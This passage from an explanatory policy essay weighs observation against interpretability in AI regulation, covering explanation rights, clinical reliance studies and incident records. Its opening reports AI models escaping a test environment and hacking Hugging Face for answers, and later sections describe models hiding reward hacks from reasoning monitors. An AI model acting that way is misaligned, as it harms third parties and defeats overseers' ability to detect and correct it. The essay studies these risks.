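The test environment had no direct internet access, but the models found a way out. They worked out that Hugging Face might hold the test answers, broke in and took them from a live database. OpenAI said all the evidence suggested that the models were "hyperfocused" on solving the test. Its security team noticed the unusual activity, while Hugging Face's team separately detected and stopped the intrusion. OpenAI later said its models had also used accounts on four other online services during the incident, and a few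 more during other tests.

People disagreed about how surprising OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face was. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called it "very weird and unprecedented", according to CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026). But Barry (2026), in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, writes that the research group Epoch AI had expected leading models to be capable of such an attack, based on expert assessments and tests of cyber skills. MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, call the harm foreseeable and blame dangerously inadequate procedures for developing and testing models.

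These judgments can all be right. It was possible to foresee that the models could break into a company, but harder to foresee that they would do so when nobody had asked them to attack that company. Still, researchers had already seen models exploit loopholes in tests, so someone could have predicted that a model with strong cyber skills might look for the answers outside its test environment.

The incident is therefore weaker evidence for the properties-first view than it might seem. Observation had revealed both the ability and the tendency to cheat, but OpenAI still had not contained the models well enough. Most of its promised improvements, including stricter access controls and closer monitoring during internal tests, would help even with a model that nobody understood.

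The incident does expose a different problem with relying on observation, which is that someone has to run a model to find out what it can do, and running a sufficiently capable model can itself be dangerous. OpenAI was trying to measure a risk when it harmed another company. Crash tests don't have this problem because a test car can't leave the building and cause damage elsewhere. Researchers also have to run a model to study its internal workings, but they can often do that with harmless tasks and without giving it powerful tools.

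MacCarthy and Beier stress that the summer's incidents involved models that no outsider could yet use, and that other targets included government websites in Australia and the United States. Many proposals assume that the public is not at risk until a model has been tested and released. A rule that applied only to released products would have missed these attacks, though ordinary computer crime or negligence law might still apply afterwards. MacCarthy and Beier want policymakers to oversee the creation of scientific protocols for AI research. Legal scholars have since discussed how governments should respond, including at a forum described in Harvard Law Today's *When AI goes rogue, who should keep it in check?* (2026).

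### Evidence that would settle the question

One way to test whether observation is enough is to have teams with different kinds of access look for the same fault. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) reports the details of the planted-flaw exercise that Amodei described. Of the four teams that investigated the model, the three that could examine its internal workings and training data found the flaw. The fourth team, which could only send the model questions and read its answers, did not find it.

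This result favours deeper access, but it comes from one model and four teams. It also doesn't separate the value of interpretability from the value of training data, since the successful teams had both. A larger trial could randomly assign many teams to three groups. The first would see only a model's behaviour, the second would also have its training records, and the third would have both, plus access to its internal workings. Each group could examine 20 flawed models, along with some sound ones to measure false alarms.

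| Flaws found out of 20, in three imagined results | Behaviour only | Behaviour and training records | Records and internal workings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation is nearly enough | 17 | 18 | 18 |
| Training records make the difference | 8 | 17 | 18 |
| Interpretability makes the difference | 8 | 9 | 17 |

The first result would support a law on independent testing, the second a duty to keep training records and show them to auditors, and the third a requirement for developers to use interpretability. The trial should include accidental flaws as well as planted ones.

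Developers could also publish predictions before they release a system. Waymo might estimate how often its cars would crash, brake suddenly or enter a closed road during their first million miles in a new city. The developer of a general-purpose model might estimate how often the model would invent a source or take an action the user had forbidden. An independent body could compare the estimates with what happened. If predictions from behaviour alone proved accurate in new conditions, regulators would have little reason to demand more. If they were accurate for cars but poor for general-purpose models, regulators could require deeper access only for the models. The comparison would be a weak test of how well developers predict disasters, because even a developer that badly underestimated the chance of one would usually see none.

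Investigators have to learn as much as possible from each rare and serious failure. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, are assessing how OpenAI's models behaved during the Hugging Face incident. It would be especially useful to know whether the same models had tried smaller escapes in earlier tests. If they had, closer attention to their behaviour might have been enough to prevent the attack. If they had shown no sign of it, the case for examining their internal workings would be much stronger.

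## Whether explanations protect the people affected

Besides developers and regulators, the people who use an AI system or are affected by it might need to understand it. A rejected borrower who knows the reason can correct a false record, and a radiologist who can see why software suspects a tumour can decide whether to believe it. If explanations work in these ways, reducing opacity also reduces harm. European law already gives many borrowers a right to a reason. Researchers have tested whether explanations help professionals such as radiologists, with mostly disappointing results.

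### The right to reasons in European law

An Austrian woman, named in court papers as CK, wanted a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month. The phone company refused because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as a poor risk. When she asked how it had assessed her, the agency said it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good.

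Her case led to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the leading ruling on what such an explanation must contain. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a machine alone makes a decision that significantly affects them. The Court held that this gives them a genuine right to an explanation. A company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for the person to understand which of her data it used.

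The Court worked out the content of the right from its purpose. The GDPR lets people contest many automated decisions and ask for a human to step in, which they can hardly do without knowing the reasons. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step in the calculation is enough, because neither would help them. A company also cannot avoid the duty because its system is complicated. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell someone how far a change in her data would have changed the result.

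Companies often object that an explanation would reveal a trade secret. Under the ruling, they must then show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. The Court found that Austrian law broke EU law by normally refusing access in such cases.

Article 86 of the AI Act adds a second right, whose current text appears in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*.

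| | GDPR | Article 86 of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Decisions a machine makes alone, with legal or similarly significant effects | Decisions an organisation bases on a listed high-risk system, with similar effects that the person thinks harm her health, safety or fundamental rights |
| Who must explain | The organisation responsible for processing the data | The organisation using the AI system |
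| What it must explain | The procedure and principles it applied to the person's data | The system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision |

Article 86 therefore adds most where an official makes the final decision with a system's help. It does not cover AI that manages critical infrastructure, and it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, predicts that its practical effect will be limited for these reasons. BEUC, the European federation of consumer groups, campaigned for the right and insists in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively.

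The date Article 86 takes effect is less clear than its wording. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives August 2, 2026, but the Digital Omnibus has since postponed the main duties for high-risk systems until December 2027. A court might have to decide whether people can use Article 86 before then.

Some people may have neither right. If a benefit agency's software selects a claimant for investigation, the agency could argue that it has not yet made a decision about her.

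### What a true explanation can leave out

Suppose a credit agency accepts applicants who score at least 40, and calculates the score like this:

score = 20 + (3 × years at current address) + (monthly income in euros ÷ 100) − (8 × missed payments)

An applicant who has lived at her address for two years, earns €1,600 a month and has one missed payment on record scores 34. The agency could truthfully tell her that she would have passed with two more years at her address. It could also say that she needed another €600 a month, or a clean payment record.

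These explanations are equally true, but some are more useful to her than others. If the missed payment is a clerical error, she can get the decision overturned only if she learns that the payment counted against her. If recent migrants tend to have short tenancies, the rule about addresses may be discriminatory, and an explanation about income would hide this. The Court's ruling reduces the problem, because she must be able to understand which data the agency used, and she has a separate right to check that the data are correct. But even a complete account of her case would not show whether the agency rejects migrants more often than other people, because that requires comparing many applicants.

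Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit, and O'Shaughnessy describes how detailed the rules have become. Lenders must disclose the principal reasons, and official guidance says that giving more than four is unlikely to help. One acceptable way to choose them is to name the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average. Some analysts argue that these notices rarely tell people anything they can act on.

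The duty to explain may still protect people who never read a notice. An officer at one lender told researchers that it makes developers ask, when they choose a variable, whether they are comfortable telling the world they rely on it. If that is typical, some of the benefit comes before anyone applies for a loan. This benefit depends on accurate explanations. In 2022 the American consumer finance regulator warned that lenders might break the rules if they took their reasons from an approximation of the model instead of the model itself.

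### London and Rudin

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019, in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, that proven accuracy can matter more than explanation in medicine. He cites effective but poorly understood drugs such as aspirin, and treatments that made sense under the theories of their time but harmed patients. London concludes that patients are safer relying on careful tests of whether something works than on a plausible explanation of why it should. He would restrict an AI system to the tasks for which researchers have shown it to be reliable.

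In the same year, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin published *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, which urges developers to build models that people can inspect. She objects to the common practice of building an opaque model and then explaining it with a second, simpler one. The second model cannot match the original in every case, or nobody would need the original. If it matches 90% of the time, it is wrong about one decision in ten, and a person affected by a decision does not know whether the explanation of it is wrong.

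Rudin also argues that people don't usually have to give up accuracy to get a model they can inspect, at least where the data consist of meaningful facts such as age or criminal record. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts have used to predict whether defendants will offend again. A model with three short rules about age, sex and previous offences was about as accurate as COMPAS.

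London and Rudin disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. One of Rudin's proposals would forbid opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions only where an inspectable model performs equally well. London could accept that, because patients would lose nothing. London and Rudin conflict where the opaque model is more accurate, and nobody knows how often that happens unless developers try both kinds. Rudin's milder proposal would supply this information by making companies report how well inspectable models do on the same task.

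Accuracy can be harder to prove than it seems. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues described how a model had learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. The pattern was real, but it existed because hospitals sent these patients straight to intensive care. Using the model to choose whom to send home could have killed people. Researchers noticed the problem because a model made of readable rules had learned the same pattern.

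More testing on old records would not have revealed this mistake, because the prediction was correct for those records. A trial that measured what happened to patients when doctors followed the model could have revealed it, but inspecting the model was cheaper and safer for patients. The case supports Rudin, and it also shows that London's standard must require proof that using a system helps patients, not just that its predictions fit past data.

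Hospitals do not always meet even the weaker standard. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) reports that hundreds of American hospitals adopted a model that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, before anyone had independently evaluated it. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors had not noticed how poorly it performed because they saw its alerts one patient at a time.

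### The Swedish mammography trial

Breast screening in Sweden is a much better example of proven accuracy. Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results of a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. Two radiologists read each scan in the group without AI. In the other group, software gave each scan a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, the software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

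Radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. They correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups, and their reading workload was 44% lower with AI. The trial mainly tested whether using AI led to more interval cancers, which appear between screenings. There were 82 with AI and 93 without. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the results ruled out an increase of 20%, the limit the researchers had set in advance.

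The 80.5% and 73.8% need some care, because of how researchers calculate them:

share detected = cancers found at screening ÷ (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

Screening found roughly 340 cancers with AI and 260 without, a difference of about 80, but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the other additional cancers might have been found at a later screening, and treating them earlier could still help, but some might never have harmed the woman. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure such overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

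Even so, this is strong evidence for London. Health authorities did not have to learn how the software produced its risk scores to find out that it could help radiologists, and an explanation alone could not have shown them this. *AI agents in Alzheimer's disease management* cites a review with a similar distinction, in which accurate but opaque AI is acceptable for low-risk screening but high-risk treatment requires full reasons. The distinction is not always easy to apply, since a tumour missed in screening can be fatal.

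The trial did not compare software that gave explanations with software that did not, so it is not evidence that explanations are useless. It also did not include an inspectable model of the kind Rudin recommends. She thinks such models are possible for images too, such as software that compares parts of a new image with examples a doctor can look at.

The marks on the scans may also have mattered, because a radiologist can check a mark quickly by looking at that part of the breast. Sánchez contrasts this with a trial in which doctors worked through complicated written cases. Doctors with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, though GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Checking a complete diagnosis takes nearly as much thought as making one, so the doctors may not have known when to trust the model. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it would account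 for both results.

### Whether explanations help people catch mistakes

However accurate the software is on average, a patient whose scan it gets wrong depends on her doctor to notice. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of scans they rated correctly fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong, a far higher rate than in real screening, so the experiment shows that radiologists can be misled but does not measure how often this happens in practice.

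Many policymakers hoped that explanations would help protect the people affected by AI. In 2023 Jabbour and colleagues published a test with 457 American clinicians, who had to judge why hospital patients were struggling to breathe. Their accuracy was 73.0% without AI. It fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased model, and by 9.1 points when they also saw images highlighting what the model had used. The difference between these drops could be due to chance. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, some of the highlighted features were plainly irrelevant, such as low bone density, but the clinicians' accuracy still did not recover.

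Newer studies mostly reach similar conclusions. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested written explanations and measured separately how people treated correct and incorrect advice. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans first alone, then with an AI prediction, and finally with an explanation as well.

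| What the researchers measured | AI without explanations | AI with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' change in accuracy with a biased model (Jabbour and colleagues) | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |
| Correct advice that people accepted (*When Modalities (Dis)Agree*) | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| Incorrect advice that people rejected (*When Modalities (Dis)Agree*) | 40.0% | 37.7% |
| Neurosurgeons' accuracy, up from 82.5% alone | 87.7% | 88.5% |

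Of these differences, only the increase in accepting correct advice was statistically significant. That increase can make explanations look more protective than they are. If the AI were right in 900 of 1,000 cases, then at the rates in the table, explanations would lead people to accept about 42 more correct recommendations, which would improve their overall performance. But people would reject about 38 of the 100 wrong recommendations, compared with 40 without explanations. A hospital that looked only at overall performance would conclude that explanations helped its doctors catch errors, when they had only made the doctors more willing to agree with the AI.

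People's own opinions are also a poor guide to whether explanations protect them. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 200 participants judged factual claims with help from AI. They rated explanations as helpful, but explanations did not measurably change how often they followed wrong advice. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes research in which longer explanations made people more confident in an AI system's answers without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

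Some results are more encouraging. In earlier fact-checking studies, according to *Show me the evidence* (2026), smooth summaries could persuade people of false conclusions. The paper's own explanations extracted relevant parts of the evidence and showed how they supported the AI system's verdict. These explanations did not increase reliance on wrong advice, but that does not mean they helped people catch more errors. The study used much the same kinds of explanation as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, and the two may report the same experiment, so they should not count as independent evidence.

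*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review published in June 2026, describes a study in which explanations improved clinicians' overall performance at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. The review also reports that people sometimes relied too much on AI when explanations were very reassuring or time was short. So the design of an explanation and the time people have to read it probably both matter.

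Changing the procedure may work better than improving the explanation. *AI interventions as hypothesis cues* cites evidence that people rely less on bad advice if they have to form their own judgement before they see it. A radiologist could record a first impression before looking at the software's marks. This would lose some of the time that AI saves, but a hospital could do it even with a completely opaque system.

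### What models write about their own reasoning

A language model can give an explanation to anyone who asks, but the explanation may have little to do with how the model reached its answer. When Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models sample questions whose correct answer was always option A, the models tended to choose A for the next question too. Their written reasoning gave other reasons for the choice and almost never mentioned the pattern.

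Models that write out long reasoning before they answer give somewhat better explanations, but not reliable ones. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) added hints to test questions and looked at cases where a hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in about 39%. These models are old now, but Anthropic says it still treats such reasoning cautiously in its safety research because it may not be faithful.

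The Court of Justice requires a company to explain the principles it actually applied. If a bank used a language model to reject an applicant and then asked it why, the answer could be clear and polite but still fall short of this requirement if it didn't describe the principles used in the decision.

Written reasoning can nevertheless expose misbehaviour. In March 2025 OpenAI researchers described in *CoT Monitoring* how they read an advanced model's reasoning and caught it cheating on a programming task. They also found that penalising a model for reasoning about cheating could teach it to hide its intentions and keep cheating.

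Google came across the same problem by accident. In October, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduced the company's safety work on a new model. The accompanying safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that was not part of any production model. Google had mistakenly applied a penalty for shortcuts, or "reward hacks", to the model's written reasoning as well as its solutions. Words related to hacking became 61% less frequent, but features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

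The 61% describes the model's vocabulary and not the number of hacks it discussed openly. Suppose it took 1,000 shortcuts in some period at the start, and the total then rose by 26%:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All shortcuts | 1,000 | 1,260 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 888 | 801 |
| Not mentioned | 112 | 459 |

On these assumptions, openly discussed shortcuts fell by only about 10%, while silent ones quadrupled. Someone who searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have thought the model had largely stopped cheating. A careful reader would have found most of the shortcuts but missed far more than before.

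Google had some evidence that the penalty was responsible. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the model's references to hacking stayed roughly constant. Google uses the episode to illustrate why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. This was a single small run, but the result fits what OpenAI had found.

Avoiding such penalties may not be enough. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* used a common training technique that discourages a model from drifting far from its original behaviour. The models learned to cheat while their reasoning described an honest attempt at the task. A rule requiring developers to keep and disclose written reasoning would therefore help investigators but could not guarantee that the reasoning was true.

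### What interpretability can and cannot detect

Researchers can check a model's explanation of how it reached an answer by examining its internal workings. In 2025, Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly added 36 and 59. One set of calculations estimated the answer while another worked out its last digit. When researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it wrongly said it had used the method children learn at school, adding the units and carrying the one.

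In the same work, Anthropic's researchers said the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only part of what the model was doing.

Interpretability is most useful when researchers have some idea of what they are looking for. They can watch for a known warning sign, as OpenAI did with the pattern linked to toxic characters, or investigate a model that has already behaved strangely. This falls short of the general scan that Amodei hoped for in 2025, and Anthropic's own team has since turned to more immediate uses.

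Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, doubts that a reliable scan for deception is coming soon. The main problem, he argues in his 2025 essay *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, is that researchers cannot prove a model is free of deception. Current tools miss part of what happens inside a model, so researchers who find no deception may have looked in the wrong place. Nanda thinks tests of behaviour have serious weaknesses too, and he still wants developers to use interpretability as one of several layers of protection.

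Even a good detector of deception would raise mostly false alarms if deception were rare. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is deceptive, and a tool catches 95% of deceptive answers but also wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. In a million answers, it would catch 95 of the 100 deceptive ones and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real. A developer could still use the tool to choose which answers to examine more closely, but a regulator could not treat an alarm as proof of deception, or the absence of one as proof of honesty.

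None of this yet gives someone like CK a reason she could dispute. For credit scores and similar decisions, Rudin's inspectable models are still a more practical way to give people a reason that is true and usable.

### Trials that would settle the point

Most experiments test whether explanations help professionals who use AI. A better one would randomly assign radiologists to an opaque system, the same system with explanations, or an inspectable system of similar accuracy, and count how many of the AI's errors each group caught. It would have to be large. If radiologists normally reject 40% of wrong suggestions, researchers would need roughly 385 wrong suggestions in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise to 50%. If the system errs in 5% of cases, they would need about 7,700 scans per group, and more if a few radiologists read most of them. This is one reason researchers plant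 so many errors in small studies.

If the opaque system with explanations did no better than the one without, regulators could stop treating such explanations as a safeguard and ask for proof of accuracy instead. If the inspectable system did best, regulators would have a strong reason to adopt Rudin's rule.

There is much less evidence about the people the decisions affect. None of the experiments above shows whether a rejected borrower is more likely to overturn a wrong decision after receiving an explanation. Lenders or benefit agencies could test this by randomly varying what they send to people they reject. Some would get a list of the main reasons, and others would be told what change in their data would have altered the result. In Europe, everyone would have to receive at least what the law requires. Independent reviewers would also need to check a random sample of the decisions, because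 a high number of appeals is good only if the people who win them were right.

If one kind of letter led to many more successful appeals against wrong decisions, courts could ask for that kind. If people rarely appealed wrong decisions no matter what the letter said, agencies would protect them better by reviewing a sample of refusals without waiting for complaints.

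## Which harms have occurred and whether one concern crowds out the other

Many supporters of the outputs-first view recommend that policymakers who cannot deal with every risk at once start with the harms AI has already caused. Their opponents reply that a list of known harms leaves out those that nobody noticed or that have not happened yet. The disagreement matters less if governments can work on one kind of risk without paying less attention to the other.

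### What the incident records contain

The AI Incident Database, a nonprofit project, collects reports of harm and near misses involving AI. By October 2025, five years after its launch, it contained more than 1,200 incidents, 279 of them added since January. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) uses the database to study how AI systems harm people. Hoffmann, a researcher at CSET, identified six mechanisms from more than 200 incidents that CSET had already examined, then tested them on a random sample of 200. The last column below relates each mechanism to the distinction between outputs and properties, which Hoffmann does not use.

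| Mechanism | Example | Part played by an intrinsic property |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | Apps that make fake nude images of real people | None, because the app works as intended |
| Misuse | Hackers who use ChatGPT to help with phishing | Small, though better safeguards might help |
| Attack on an AI system | Prompts that get past a chatbot's safeguards | Large |
| AI failure | An algorithm that miscalculates disabled people's care hours | Large |
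| Failure of human oversight | Staff who accept software's faulty accusations of cheating | Shared with the staff |
| Integration harm | Starbucks software that gave workers erratic shifts | None, because the software did its job |

AI failures, which include errors, malfunctions and biased output, were by far the most common mechanism, contributing to 89 of the 200 incidents, or about 45%. Allowing for sampling error, the share in the whole database is probably between 38% and 51%. In 48 incidents somebody meant to cause harm, but Hoffmann could not tell whether they had built a system for the purpose or misused an ordinary one. Some incidents involved several mechanisms.

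Every incident of actual harm in the database involves a harmful output, but many happened because a system did not work as people expected. The record therefore supports the properties-first view more than the phrase "harms that have occurred" might suggest. In Arkansas, an algorithm decided how many hours of home care people with disabilities received. It mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, and miscalculated the hours of more than 19% of beneficiaries. People complained repeatedly, but neither the state agency nor the supplier found the error until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software.

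In other cases, people could have spotted the problem from outputs alone. The testing company ETS used voice recognition to find people who had sat an English test on someone else's behalf. Over three years, the software flagged 97% of the recordings, a rate high enough to raise doubts about its accuracy. Staff still declared more than half of the flagged tests invalid, and the British government cancelled visas because of the results.

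Neither kind of inspection would have prevented every incident. Chicago police used a gunshot detection system that sent officers out about 70 times a day, and officers then took longer to reach people who had called 911. A perfectly understood and accurate detector could have had the same effect, because the harm came from how the police divided their time.

### Whether more capable systems do more harm

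Hoffmann concludes that harm has so far correlated only weakly with model capabilities. Many of the incidents involved single-purpose software, such as programs for scheduling shifts or scoring defendants, which would fall far below any legal threshold for training compute.

This conclusion rests on examples, because Hoffmann did not calculate a correlation. Doing so would have been difficult, since press reports often do not identify the model, and it would also require knowing how many systems of each kind were in use. Suppose a million simple systems cause 100 incidents in a year, while ten advanced models cause 20. The simple systems cause most of the incidents, but the advanced models average two incidents each, compared with one for every 10,000 simple systems. A regulator who wanted to reduce the total would look at the simple systems first, while one with time to inspect only ten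 systems would choose the advanced models.

Hoffmann also found that incidents of malicious misuse more often involved general-purpose models than specialised ones, so capability seems to matter for some kinds of harm. The data end before 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test. The study gives good reason not to rely on compute thresholds alone, but it is weak evidence about what more capable models will do.

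### Harms that are missing from the records

The database depends on journalism, so Hoffmann warns that it contains too many attention-grabbing incidents and probably too few less spectacular ones, such as integration harms. A woman who finds a fake nude picture of herself knows she has been wronged, and a reporter can describe what happened, but a man whose benefit claim an opaque system wrongly rejects may think he was simply ineligible.

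Suppose AI produces 1,000 fake intimate images and 1,000 wrongful refusals of benefits in a year. If journalists report one image in ten but only one refusal in 100, the database will gain 100 image incidents and ten refusals. It can therefore understate the harm that opacity causes. This is a problem for rights advocates too, because many of the missing cases are the unfair decisions they most want to prevent.

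Incidents also vary in size. ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS, which scores defendants, covered more than 18,000 people, and Hoffmann thinks the scores probably contributed to thousands of unjust decisions. The database also has at least 11 incidents of wrongful arrest after faulty facial recognition. Counting incidents could easily make it seem that the arrests affected more people.

Some harms never happen as a single event. Hoffmann's examples include the energy AI uses, students who rely on it too much, and the effect of AI companions on human relationships.

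A short record without a disaster is poor evidence that one is unlikely. If a particular catastrophe has not happened in five years, we can rule out, with 95% confidence, only an annual chance above about 45%. Near misses can help, but investigators have to judge how close each one came to disaster.

### What 272 experts expect

Experts can consider harms that have not been recorded. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. 214 experts completed all three rounds.

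The survey covered the 24 categories of the AI Risk Repository. For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that it might cause by 2030, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. An expert who thought there was a 20% chance of catastrophic harm, 30% of severe, 30% of substantial and 20% of minor would give a mean severity of 3.5:

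(0.2 × 5) + (0.3 × 4) + (0.3 × 3) + (0.2 × 2) = 3.5

Experts did this twice, first assuming that companies and governments would carry on as they were, and then that both would take practical, cost-effective precautions.

| Risk | Experts who claimed expertise | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe | Chance with precautions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
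| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |
| Discrimination | 100 | 3.44 or less | At least 5% | 5–10% |
| Lack of robustness | 127 | 3.44 or less | At least 5% | 5–10% |
| Opacity | 163 | 3.44 or less | At least 5% | 5–10% |

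The ranges for the last three risks follow from the survey's general results. None of the three was among the five most severe, all 24 risks had at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and only five stayed above 10% with precautions. (The other two were environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment.)

The survey gives limited support for putting a model's properties first. Dangerous capabilities ranked highest, but that category includes harm by people who misuse them, so some of its rating reflects harmful uses. Opacity and lack of robustness did not make the top five, although more experts claimed to know about them than about dangerous capabilities.

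Opacity is hard to rate in this way because it usually causes harm indirectly. If developers failed to notice that a model could help design a weapon, and someone then killed people with that weapon, an expert could attribute the deaths to opacity, to dangerous capabilities or to weapons. Opacity's lower rating is therefore weak evidence that reducing opacity would save few lives.

The scale also makes it hard to compare discrimination with other risks. A financial loss of $100 million counts as severe, but unequal treatment has to reach systemic oppression or "apartheid-like conditions" for the same score. Experts could also consider the financial cost of discrimination. One expert thought it would be difficult to keep that cost below $20 billion a year even with precautions, which would add up to $100 billion by 2030. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the same level may not mean the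 same thing for different types of harm.

The experts' estimates are probably too high. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Estimates from forecasting tournaments range from 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, though these are for much larger disasters, such as 800 million deaths. People who worry about AI may also have been more willing to take part in the survey, which 163 people completed out of 826 invited directly or through colleagues. Experts rated only the risks they specialised in, which may be the ones that worry them most.

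MIT's summary of the survey, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, argues that most risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years as intolerable. That is true of a well-founded 10% estimate, but the survey's figures are better evidence of which risks experts consider worse than of how likely a catastrophe is. Even the ranking is uncertain, because the five highest mean severities differ by only 0.05. When every expert could choose three top concerns from the whole list, the most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, got only 26.8%.

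The survey and the incident database are consistent, because the database shows which harms journalists have often noticed, while the survey gives experts' estimates of how bad each kind of harm could become. A government could reasonably use the database to decide where to send inspectors this year and the survey to decide which disasters to prepare for.

### Whether warnings of extinction distract the public

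Critics of warnings about human extinction often say they distract from harm that is already happening. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how people discuss risk, quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords also thought exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues.

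This dispute is about when harm might happen, so it does not exactly match the choice between outputs and properties. An opaque welfare system is a problem now, and a future weapon designed by AI would be a harmful output. But people who fear losing control of AI tend to emphasise unpredictability, while people worried about present harm tend to emphasise discrimination and other outputs. Evidence about one dispute is therefore relevant to the other.

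Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the criticism in three online experiments with 10,800 people. Two took place in the United States, and the third was split between the United States and the United Kingdom. Some participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate risks or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were and how much impact they would have.

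| Effect of reading about existential risk | First test | Repeat in Study 3 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses, so they adjusted their results to allow for chance findings. After the adjustment, three of the effects in the table remained statistically significant: both increases in AI's perceived capability to cause existential harm, and the increase of 0.18 for immediate harm. In every group, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so.

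The drop of 0.42 is the best evidence for the critics. It narrowly missed statistical significance after the adjustment (p = 0.051), and it suggests that immediate harms may seem less serious beside the end of humanity. But it did not reappear in Study 3, which had 4,800 participants. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, goes too far in treating the experiments as proof that the distraction claim is false. The experiments do make a large effect on public concern unlikely, at least from a single set of headlines, but years of alarming news coverage could have a different effect.

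There is some evidence that attention to present harms could help people who worry about long-term risks. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about extinction have failed to mobilise the public for long. They found that concern about AI increases when messages are about more immediate problems, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. If worried voters then support stricter regulation in general, both causes could benefit.

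### Researchers who ignore each other

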